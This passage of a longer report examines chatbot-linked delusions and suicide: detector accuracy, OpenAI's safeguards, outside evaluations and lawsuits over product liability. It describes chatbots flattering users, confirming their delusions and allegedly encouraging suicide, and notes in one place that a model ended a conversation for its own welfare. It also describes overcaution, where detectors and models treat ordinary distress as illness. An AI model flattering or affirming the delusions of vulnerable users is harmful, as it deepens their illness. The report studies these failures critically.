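| Other users flagged | 9,990 | 1,000 |
| Positive predictive value | 6% | 39% |

For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one user in 1,600.

OpenAI describes this as a trade-off between precision (positive predictive value) and recall (the share of real cases that the software finds). OpenAI could raise precision by flagging only the most blatant messages, but then it would miss people who express their delusions calmly.

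A detector can also do well in a study and badly in ordinary use. The software used in *The Dynamics of Delusion* had a precision of 67% and a recall of 80% for users' messages, judged against the majority view of three human raters. But those users had already come to harm, and the software labelled 15.3% of their messages as delusional. If its precision was the same across all their messages, it wrongly flagged about 6% of those that were not delusional. Among all ChatGPT messages, only about one in 10,000 shows such signs, so with the same error rates only about one in 700 flags would be correct. Better software could fix only part of this, because the human raters agreed only moderately.

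Researchers who try to predict suicide have the same difficulty. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms flagged people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide 6.5 to 9.9 times as often as they flagged others. Spittal and colleagues then worked out what a ratio of 10 would mean in different populations:

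| Predicted event within a year | How common it is | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% |

They concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and that hospitals should assess the needs of every patient who has self-harmed. A chatbot's task is easier in one respect, because it can respond to what a user says now without forecasting the next year. Someone who types out a suicide plan needs a response regardless of their statistical risk.

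### What a flag can set off

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the company does next.

| Response | What a false alarm costs the user |
|---|---|
| A gentler, more cautious reply | A less useful or slightly patronising answer |
| A crisis line | A few seconds and some irritation |
| A switch to another model | A change of tone in the middle of a conversation |
| Human review | A stranger reads private messages |
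| A message to a trusted contact | A friend or parent gets a fright and learns something the user may have wanted to keep private |
| A call to the authorities | Police at the door, perhaps a forced psychiatric assessment |

With a positive predictive value of 6%, there are about 16 false alarms for every correct one. It is worth showing a hotline number to 16 people who don't need it to reach one who does, but sending the police to 16 people who aren't ill would be indefensible.

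OpenAI uses most of the milder responses. It shows hotline numbers and moves sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how OpenAI also tries to connect warning signs across separate conversations. When a user says something that suggests a serious risk, a specially trained model writes a short factual note, called a safety summary. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only if it is relevant to a serious concern.

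In OpenAI's tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the summaries and those written without them.

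The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT respond cautiously for reasons the user can't guess. For example, a novelist who once asked about overdoses for a plot might later get an evasive answer about her own prescription. The notes also cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they don't help a user whose delusions build over weeks without talk of violence or death.

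### Trusted contacts, reviewers and the police

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a scheme that lets an adult user nominate one other adult as a trusted contact. The contact has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, within an hour if possible, and decide whether to send the contact a notice. The notice says that suicide came up in a worrying way but includes none of the user's messages.

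According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT always tells the user before a conversation goes to the reviewers under this scheme. That is fair to the user, though some people will stop talking when they see the warning. In the sample notice, OpenAI also acknowledges that its systems may have misread the conversation.

This is a sensible design for suicide risk. Users consent while they are well, and a person reviews what the software flags before anyone else hears of it. But like gambling self-exclusion, it helps only people who expect to need it. Users can also remove their contact at any time, as someone might if she became convinced that her sister, the contact, was spying on her. GAMSTOP, by contrast, does not let gamblers cancel their exclusion early. The scheme also does not cover psychosis or mania unless the user talks about suicide.

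Human reviewers could not check all the flags from a much broader detector. With a billion users and a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector in the example would produce about 10.6 million flags a week. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 44,000 full-time reviewers, while OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might tell the police about users who threatened other people, but that it was not reporting self-harm, out of respect for privacy. The next month it said that if a suicidal user under 18 was in imminent danger and it could not reach the parents, it would contact the authorities.

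Even a justified call to the police can end in the death of the person it was meant to help. Rolling Stone reported on Alexander Taylor, a Florida man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder who came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being he had met in ChatGPT. His father called the police for help in April 2025. Taylor ran at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead.

Other developers have built detectors. Anthropic, which allows only adults to use Claude, said in December 2025 that its software looks for signs of suicidal thoughts in conversations and shows users where to get help.

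### Guessing who is under 18

Age is easier to detect than illness, mainly because teenagers are common. ChatGPT has about 100 million weekly users under 18, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's age-detection software at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. If it correctly flags the other 88 million and wrongly flags 1% of 900 million adults, 88 million of its 97 million flags are right. That is a positive predictive value of 91%, compared with 6% for psychosis at the same false-alarm rate.

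OpenAI began rolling out its age-prediction system for ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the clues the system uses, such as the account's age, the times of day when the user is active and the user's stated age. If the system is unsure, the user gets the teenage version, which limits content such as depictions of self-harm and sexual or romantic role play. Parents who link their account to their child's can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off its memory and receive alerts if their child seems to be in acute distress.

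An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that an outside company, Persona, does the check and deletes the images within seven days. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults have complained about the intrusion. Still, an adult can correct the mistake in a few minutes, while a mistaken message to a worried parent can't be corrected that quickly.

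In 2025, Google began estimating the ages of its American account holders from clues such as their searches. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went further in November 2025 and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with them.

Age limits leave out most of the people known to have developed delusions while using chatbots. The median age in the Human Line Project's reports was 35.

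### Changes for every user

A developer that changes its chatbot for everyone doesn't have to find the users at risk. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to encourage users' relationships with other people and to avoid affirming beliefs with no basis in reality.

Reducing flattery is a loss for users who liked it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' posts about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some complained that constant validation made people feel justified in cutting off friends, or that praise from a program that praises everything is worthless. Others valued the replies as easily available support. The October update may also have made ChatGPT slightly less accurate. Its score on 4,000 factual questions fell from 46% to 44%.

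ChatGPT also suggests a break during long sessions, and Character.AI has told users when they have been on its site for an hour. These reminders cost developers almost nothing, but OpenAI has given no figures on how many people take the break. Evidence from gambling is discouraging, since a prompt to set a deposit limit made no difference to how much players lost. A pop-up is also unlikely to stop a user with delusions, such as the belief that he is about to save the world.

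Limits on session length or on how much the chatbot remembers would be harder to ignore. A chatbot that starts afresh no longer has hundreds of earlier messages in which it agreed with the user, but it also loses the warning signs that safety summaries are meant to preserve. A hard limit on session length could also cut off a frightened person in the middle of the night. As a compromise, the chatbot could discard the story it developed with the user but keep a brief note of the danger.

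### OpenAI's own results

OpenAI says the October 2025 update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. It measured this in ordinary use and automated tests, and by asking psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 replies.

| | Fewer substandard replies in ordinary use | Acceptable replies in automated tests, before and after | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
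|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The first two columns of results compare the update with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. All three methods show a substantial improvement, but OpenAI wrote the standards. It also did not publish the rate of substandard replies in ordinary use, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

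The jump from 27% to 92% probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The old version was therefore bound to score poorly, and almost any change would have raised the score.

The clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of replies. If half the replies were bad, chance agreement would be 50%, so this is well above chance but far from a consensus. There is no settled view of what a chatbot should say to a person with delusions, and a company can't train a model to a more exact standard than its experts share.

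### Tests by outsiders

In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Elaine Shen and colleagues sent 79 messages with signs of psychosis and 79 similar messages without them to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated the 474 replies without knowing which version produced them. The odds of a worse rating were higher for the psychotic messages than for the others: 43 times as high with free ChatGPT, 14 times with GPT-4o and 9 times with the paid version of GPT-5.

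An odds ratio of 43 means that bad replies were more common, but less than 43 times as common. If 5% of replies to ordinary messages and 70% of replies to psychotic ones were inappropriate, the odds ratio would be about 44, but inappropriate replies would be only 14 times as common. The result is still alarming. Shen and colleagues ran their tests in August 2025, before OpenAI's update, and *JAMA Psychiatry* published the study in March 2026. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) quotes their view that every version performed at a level "that would be considered unacceptable in a clinical or public health context". It also notes that at least two newer versions had come out by then.

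Testing how a chatbot behaves over the course of a conversation takes more than a single message. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues had a language model play users who each had one of five vulnerabilities, including psychosis, mania and depression, and one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief or help with a risky plan. The simulated users held 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges with nine chatbots, and another model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

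Replies were most worrying for simulated users with psychosis or mania, and got worse as conversations went on. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest (best) average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Because Anthropic's models had played the users and scored the replies, the researchers repeated Claude's test with an OpenAI model in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest.

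They also replaced the first seriously worrying reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies improved only slightly, by about 0.4 points on average, but the improvement lasted for at least five exchanges.

Agreement between the scoring model and clinicians was fairly low, about the same as agreement among the clinicians themselves. The simulated users were also designed to provoke bad replies, so the University of Oxford warns against using the results to estimate how often such replies occur in ordinary use.

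### When distress comes with a delusion

A chatbot that handles suicidal users well may still fail when the same distress is part of a delusion. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated 4,200 conversations in matched pairs. Both users in a pair grew more distressed and eventually talked of harming themselves or others, but one also had a delusion, such as believing that the suffering served a spiritual purpose.

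The six models recognised distress about equally well whether or not a delusion was present, but they directed the user to help up to 4.5 times less often when one was. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% to 61% for four models that anyone can download and run. A safe default in ChatGPT does not protect people who use one of those four models instead.

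Aquilina and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by telling a model to assess the user's distress before replying, but it still confirmed delusions. Having the model assess whether the user was delusional and then draft guidance for its own reply helped, although it still referred deluded users to help less often than other users. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports a similar result from simulations in which the model received a score for how delusional the user's latest post was. The last two methods depend on a detector, and Aquilina and colleagues found theirs unreliable on the models where it was most needed.

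### Long conversations

The most realistic test uses the words of people who came to harm. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, took 589 passages from the chat logs of 18 such users and had current models write the next reply at each point. A language model then checked the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings. Here are some of the results:

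| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Delusional content | Personal or romantic attachment | Help with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86% | 67% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50% | 36% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 11% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70% | 53% | 12% |

The original conversations are a misleading baseline. Most were with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o did much better when the researchers retested it. They had picked the worst passages, and a model's second attempt at its worst replies will usually look better. The retest also lacked ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions, which may have made the original replies worse. Comparing the retested GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 is fairer, and the fall from 50% to 16% is still a big improvement. OpenAI claimed an improvement of about the same size for its October update, though for a different pair of models.

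Newer or larger models were not always safer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced more delusional content than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed more attachment than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Models also responded less safely in longer conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage a suicidal user from self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This is the best evidence for limiting session length, since most safety tests use far shorter conversations.

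Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, which used a single simulated user who believed that reality was a computer simulation. They tested five models at the first message, after 50 exchanges and after all 116. 404 Media reported that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini did worst, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best. With the long history, the weaker models did worse, but the safer ones intervened more firmly. A good model can apparently treat a long, strange conversation as evidence that something is wrong, but the real logs in DelusionEval suggest that even recent models don't do so reliably.

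### Too little caution and too much

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an imaginary user who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep and who gradually became psychotic. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never treated him as ill. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated him as ill from day 21 but never advised him to step away from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated him as ill on day 3 and told him to stop talking to it and seek professional help. It gave this advice on 28 of the 30 days.

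It isn't obvious whether a chatbot should keep talking to a user at risk. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, the chatbot plainly tells a user who thinks aircraft are stealing his thoughts that this is impossible, suggests calling a hotline, and then says "Let's keep talking". That is poor advice if the chatbot has become part of the delusion. But a frightened person with nobody else to talk to may be better off with a sensible chatbot than alone.

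Sterna and colleagues consider Claude Haiku 4.5's reaction premature, but their test couldn't measure how often such caution is mistaken, because their user always became psychotic. A chatbot that told every tired person to see a psychiatrist would have flagged him on the first day. Measuring false alarms requires controls, such as Shen and colleagues' 79 ordinary messages or the mentally healthy users that Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated. If developers train a chatbot only on tests without such controls, it is likely to treat grief, religion and insomnia as symptoms.

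Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on day 30. Anthropic gave some Claude models this ability to protect the model's welfare, not the user's. An abrupt end could frighten someone in the middle of a psychotic episode, or could seem to confirm the delusion.

### What happened to the users

All of these tests measure chatbots' replies, but a better reply may not help a user who ignores it or moves to a chatbot that agrees with him. Gambling researchers have gone further by measuring what users do after an intervention. When Norway's state gambling company phoned the players who had lost the most money, researchers measured how much those players lost over the following year.

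The closest equivalent for chatbots is a randomised trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic chatbot made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. This is evidence that reducing sycophancy could benefit ordinary users, and perhaps slow the withdrawal from other people that often precedes psychosis.

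The trial was far too small to show whether less sycophancy prevents psychosis, because a group of 1,400 adults would normally have about 0.02 first episodes in three weeks.

OpenAI could learn more from its existing safeguards by asking users who saw a hotline number whether they called it, and asking trusted contacts whether they got in touch with the user and whether the alarm was justified. Many people would not reply, but the answers would give a first estimate of how many alarms are false and how many lead to help.

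## Do injured users have a claim if most people would have been unharmed?

Under American law, a company can owe compensation to someone its product injured even if the product harms almost no one else. The injured person has to show that the product was defective or the company was careless, and that this helped cause the injury. Judges are only beginning to apply these rules to chatbots. In cases involving psychosis, causation will probably be the hardest part to prove.

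### When a maker must warn a sensitive few

State courts make most American product liability law, and many of them draw on the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Comment k to section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) covers unusually sensitive consumers, typically people with allergies. A maker must warn about an ingredient if a substantial number of people are allergic to it, if consumers don't generally know of the danger or wouldn't expect to find the ingredient in that product, and if the maker could reasonably have foreseen the risk at the time of sale. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains that a seller of eggs need not warn people with an egg allergy, because the law presumes that they know about it.

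Comment k gives no figure for a "substantial number". The plaintiff normally has to show that other people share her sensitivity, and the more severe the injury, the fewer people need to share it. Courts applied the idea loosely in older cases. In 1957 a federal appeals court revived a claim over a deodorant although the maker had received only 373 complaints from 82 million jars. In 1964 a New York court rejected a claim against another deodorant maker, even though its complaint rate was higher, with four complaints from about 600,000 sales.

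If a chatbot seriously harmed one in 10,000 of a billion users, it would harm 100,000 people, and psychosis and suicide are among the most severe injuries. Harm that widespread and severe would strongly support a duty to warn, but nobody knows the real rate. The plaintiffs' lawyers in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) wrote that ChatGPT poses life-threatening risks to "a significant percentage of the U.S. population". The evidence doesn't support a claim that broad, and comment k doesn't require one.

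Comment k deals only with warnings. A passage quoted in *Mountain v. Procter and Gamble Company*, an allergy case from 1970, suggests that a maker need not change a formula that is safe for "the overwhelming majority of its users", but may have to warn the few it could seriously injure. Warnings work for allergies because someone who reads the label can avoid the product, but they work badly for a first episode of psychosis, which few users expect.

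So the chatbot plaintiffs also argue that the design was defective. Under the Restatement (Third), they have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Some states require less. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law* (Steenson, 1998) notes that Minnesota did not make proof of an alternative design part of the plaintiff's basic case. In California, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

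Even when a product helps hundreds of millions of people a little and injures only a few, the relevant benefit is only what users would lose under the safer design. A court should therefore compare GPT-4o with a less flattering version of it, not with no chatbot at all.

### Latex gloves

Linda Green, a hospital worker in Milwaukee, developed a severe allergy to the latex gloves she wore at work. She sued the manufacturer, and a jury awarded her $1 million. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals upheld the verdict in *Green v. Smith & Nephew AHP, Inc.* (2000), and the state's supreme court agreed the following year. Experts had testified that between 5% and 17% of users were allergic to latex. The manufacturer could have used less powder and removed more of the protein that causes the allergy.

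Here is how her case and the chatbot cases compare under comment k:

| Condition for a duty to warn | Latex gloves | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| A substantial number of people are at risk | 5% to 17% of users | Unknown, perhaps a tiny share of a billion people |
| Consumers don't generally know of the danger | Met | Met at first, less clearly so since the publicity of 2025 |
| The maker could foresee the risk at the time of sale | Doubtful | Disputed, but easier to show for each later version |

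Green might well have lost under comment k, because hardly anyone knew of the link when she became allergic. She won because Wisconsin then held makers liable for a defective design whether or not they could have foreseen the danger. The state has since adopted a test that is stricter for plaintiffs. Chatbot plaintiffs can point to warnings published from 2023 onwards, but they have no figure comparable to the 5% to 17% in Green's case.

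### Taking the victim as found

A different rule, called the eggshell-skull rule, applies once a plaintiff has proved fault. If a careless driver bumps a man with an unusually thin skull and fractures it, the driver must pay for the whole fracture, even though anyone else would only have had a bruise. The rule determines how much the wrongdoer owes, but it doesn't help a plaintiff prove fault.

The rule covers mental illness too. In *Steinhauser v. Hertz* (1970), a 14-year-old girl was physically unhurt in a car crash but began to behave strangely within minutes, and doctors later diagnosed schizophrenia. A jury found against her, but a federal appeals court ordered a new trial because the crash could have set off the illness even if she was already predisposed to it. The court added that the defendants could argue for lower damages if she would probably have developed schizophrenia anyway.

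Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If he proves that ChatGPT was defective and made him worse, OpenAI can't avoid liability by showing that a healthy user would have dismissed the replies, though it can try to show that he would have relapsed that month even without ChatGPT.

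### The main cases

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to talking with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the chatbot urged him to "come home" to it moments before his death. The companies replied that the chatbot's words were protected speech, that the app was a service, not a product, and that they had no duty to prevent his death.

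In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others go forward. A judge must assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway made no finding about why Sewell died. The families and companies in this and several similar cases settled in January 2026. The filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026).

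The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT became his confidant and coached him in suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their claim that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material. Their amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, makes separate claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

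OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. This doesn't contradict the parents' account, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a hotline and still say something terrible in other messages.

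In February 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the Raines' case and 11 others against OpenAI to proceed together, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. Five of the eight cases in the original request concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, is one of the surviving plaintiffs.

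The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December 2026. Whether ChatGPT is a product was still in dispute. One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death by describing how ancient Stoics died, and that it agreed to help schedule social media posts to appear after his death. If the family is right, OpenAI's October 2025 changes did not solve the problem.

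Stein-Erik Soelberg, the Connecticut man who asked ChatGPT to find hidden messages in a food receipt, was 56 when he killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. Her heirs are suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT validated his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). Adams was not the user, so an on-screen warning could not have reached her.

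Emily Lyons filed a separate federal suit over the same deaths. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause it, arguing that it was too similar to the state case. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused because the state case might not resolve everything, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

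Google faces a similar claim. Joel Gavalas alleges that its chatbot, Gemini, drew his 36-year-old son Jonathan into delusions and sent him to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport before Jonathan killed himself (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). Jonathan first used Gemini for help with writing and shopping, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google responds to lawsuit alleging Gemini coached a man to kill himself* (2026).

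### Product, service or speech

Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, generally applies to products and not to services. Courts have usually refused to treat ideas as products. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, discusses two people who needed liver transplants after eating poisonous mushrooms that an encyclopedia had described as safe, and who lost their lawsuit against the publisher.

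In Garcia's case, Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the app. The judge in the Los Angeles social media trial made much the same distinction, according to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner.

Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot. Infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts contain, whereas flattery consists of words. Still, sycophancy looks more like design than opinion, because a chatbot that agrees with the user about physics, a divorce and a conspiracy isn't expressing a view about any of them. The plaintiffs seem to have a much stronger argument when they challenge that general tendency than when they challenge a single sentence.

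Even if OpenAI persuades Schulman that ChatGPT is a service, the plaintiffs can still sue for negligence. The First Amendment's protection of free speech is a bigger threat to their case. A commentator at AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that it covers chatbots' output and would defeat most such claims unless the output met the very strict test for incitement.

Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. She thought the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that no appeal court reviewed her view, because the case settled. In a defamation case the same month, a Georgia judge applied the usual rules for a publisher's speech to ChatGPT's output. Other judges may therefore disagree with Conway.

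### Could the company have known, and did it have to act?

Negligence depends on whether a company could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, even if it couldn't foresee the particular victim. Garcia alleged that Google employees had warned years earlier that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, and Conway found Garcia's allegations about known risks sufficient. Foreseeability should be easier to prove in later cases. OpenAI described the dangers of its sycophantic update in spring 2025, and by that October it was estimating how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal intent each week.

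American law generally does not require people to rescue a stranger, even if they know the stranger is in trouble. In 1988 the California Supreme Court ruled that a church's counsellors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had advised. Therapists have more extensive duties, and hospitals must protect patients in their custody. Conway accepted that Character.AI never had custody of Sewell, but she still found a possible duty because Florida law requires anyone who creates a foreseeable risk, and can control it, to take precautions.

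For chatbots, it seems better to ask whether the product contributed to the harm or only failed to prevent it. Someone who sees a stranger drowning may walk past, but not if he pushed the stranger in. Likewise, OpenAI is not a bystander if ChatGPT made a user's crisis worse, though it is much closer to being one if the user arrived in crisis and ChatGPT responded sensibly.

Plaintiffs in some shooting cases want courts to go further and recognize a duty to warn. Michigan Public reports that families of victims in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and should have told the authorities. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

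Courts would be wrong to treat every automated flag as knowledge that a user is at risk. In the earlier example of a psychosis detector, only 6% of flags were correct. A rule that made companies liable for whatever their detectors found would also give them a reason to stop using them. A more reasonable rule would require companies to act carefully on clear evidence, such as a message that sets out a suicide plan.

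### Does a suicide break the chain?

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that relieved everyone else of responsibility. The main exceptions were institutions with custody of the person, and wrongdoers who caused a mental illness that left the victim unable to resist the impulse. California's courts have recognised the second exception since 1960. It fits someone who killed himself during a psychosis that a chatbot caused, though less well if he planned his death calmly over several weeks.

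The plaintiffs have a stronger argument. If a chatbot is defective because it encourages suicidal people, suicide is the harm that a safer design should prevent, and it makes little sense to excuse the company because that harm happened. But the plaintiffs still have to show that the chatbot made a difference. Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule this out, though they allow OpenAI to argue that he might have died anyway.

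Claims about warnings face a similar difficulty because the plaintiff has to show that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. Geistfeld argues in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation* that this requirement undermines the purpose of the law. Garcia could say that she would have kept her son off the app had she known of the danger, but the family of a 48-year-old who made his own decisions would find that harder to say.

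### When the illness also occurs without the product

A civil plaintiff has to show that the product more likely than not contributed to the injury. In the invented example of the app, new episodes of psychosis rise from 30,000 to 40,000 a year. For each of the 40,000 people affected, the chance that the app caused the episode is 10,000 ÷ 40,000, or 25%. If statistics were their only evidence, all 40,000 would lose, including the 10,000 whom the app injured.

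The figure passes 50% only when the product more than doubles the risk. A federal appeals court applied that test in 1995 to a morning-sickness drug that parents blamed for birth defects, and the parents lost. Courts using the test can also compensate too many people. If the app raised the number of episodes from 30,000 to 70,000, the chance that it caused any one person's episode would be 57%, and all 70,000 people could win, although 30,000 of them would have fallen ill anyway. Someone who developed agranulocytosis on clozapine would easily meet the test, since the condition is so rare without the drug.

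Chatbot plaintiffs therefore need evidence about their own case, and the chat logs often provide an unusually good record. Suppose a man with no psychiatric history adopts a delusion that the chatbot suggested first, stops sleeping as the conversations lengthen, and recovers soon after he quits using it. A jury could reasonably blame the chatbot. The jury would be much harder to persuade if he had the delusion before the chatbot mentioned it, or if he had relapsed every spring for ten years. He doesn't have to show that the chatbot was the only cause, and showing that it made an existing illness worse can be enough.

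### What lawsuits can achieve

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over information that researchers mostly lack, such as internal emails, test results and records of which version a user had. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment because the first filings often leave out important facts. That is fair, but OpenAI holds many of those facts itself. The public may not see what a lawsuit uncovers, since courts can keep documents confidential and a settlement can end a case before trial.

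Unlike drug monitoring, a successful suit or a settlement can compensate a family. But the 33 suits provide almost no evidence of how common the harm is, because the people who sue are not a representative sample of those harmed. A plaintiff needs saved conversations, a lawyer and usually a relative who noticed what was happening. A death is also easier to present to a jury than a month of psychosis followed by a lost job.

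State governments can sue without proving who became ill and why. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta. In a consumer protection case, a state can usually win penalties by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that a chatbot caused anyone's psychosis.

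### The new European rules

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024), claimants do not have to prove carelessness. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can still rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that the illness began before the person used the chatbot.

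Unusually sensitive users may still struggle to win a claim, because the test is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. The test also takes into account the needs of the group for whom the company intended the product, which should help users of a chatbot sold as a companion for lonely or anxious people more than users of one sold to everybody. The directive's preamble also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product, so companies will probably argue that a chatbot's replies are information.

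## What do chatbot laws now require of developers?

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots. All of these laws require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to refer suicidal users to help, and most give children extra protection. They require almost nothing for an adult who is losing touch with reality but hasn't mentioned suicide.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws duty by duty. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington will take effect in 2027. In autumn 2026, California and New York each added a stricter law for under-18s.

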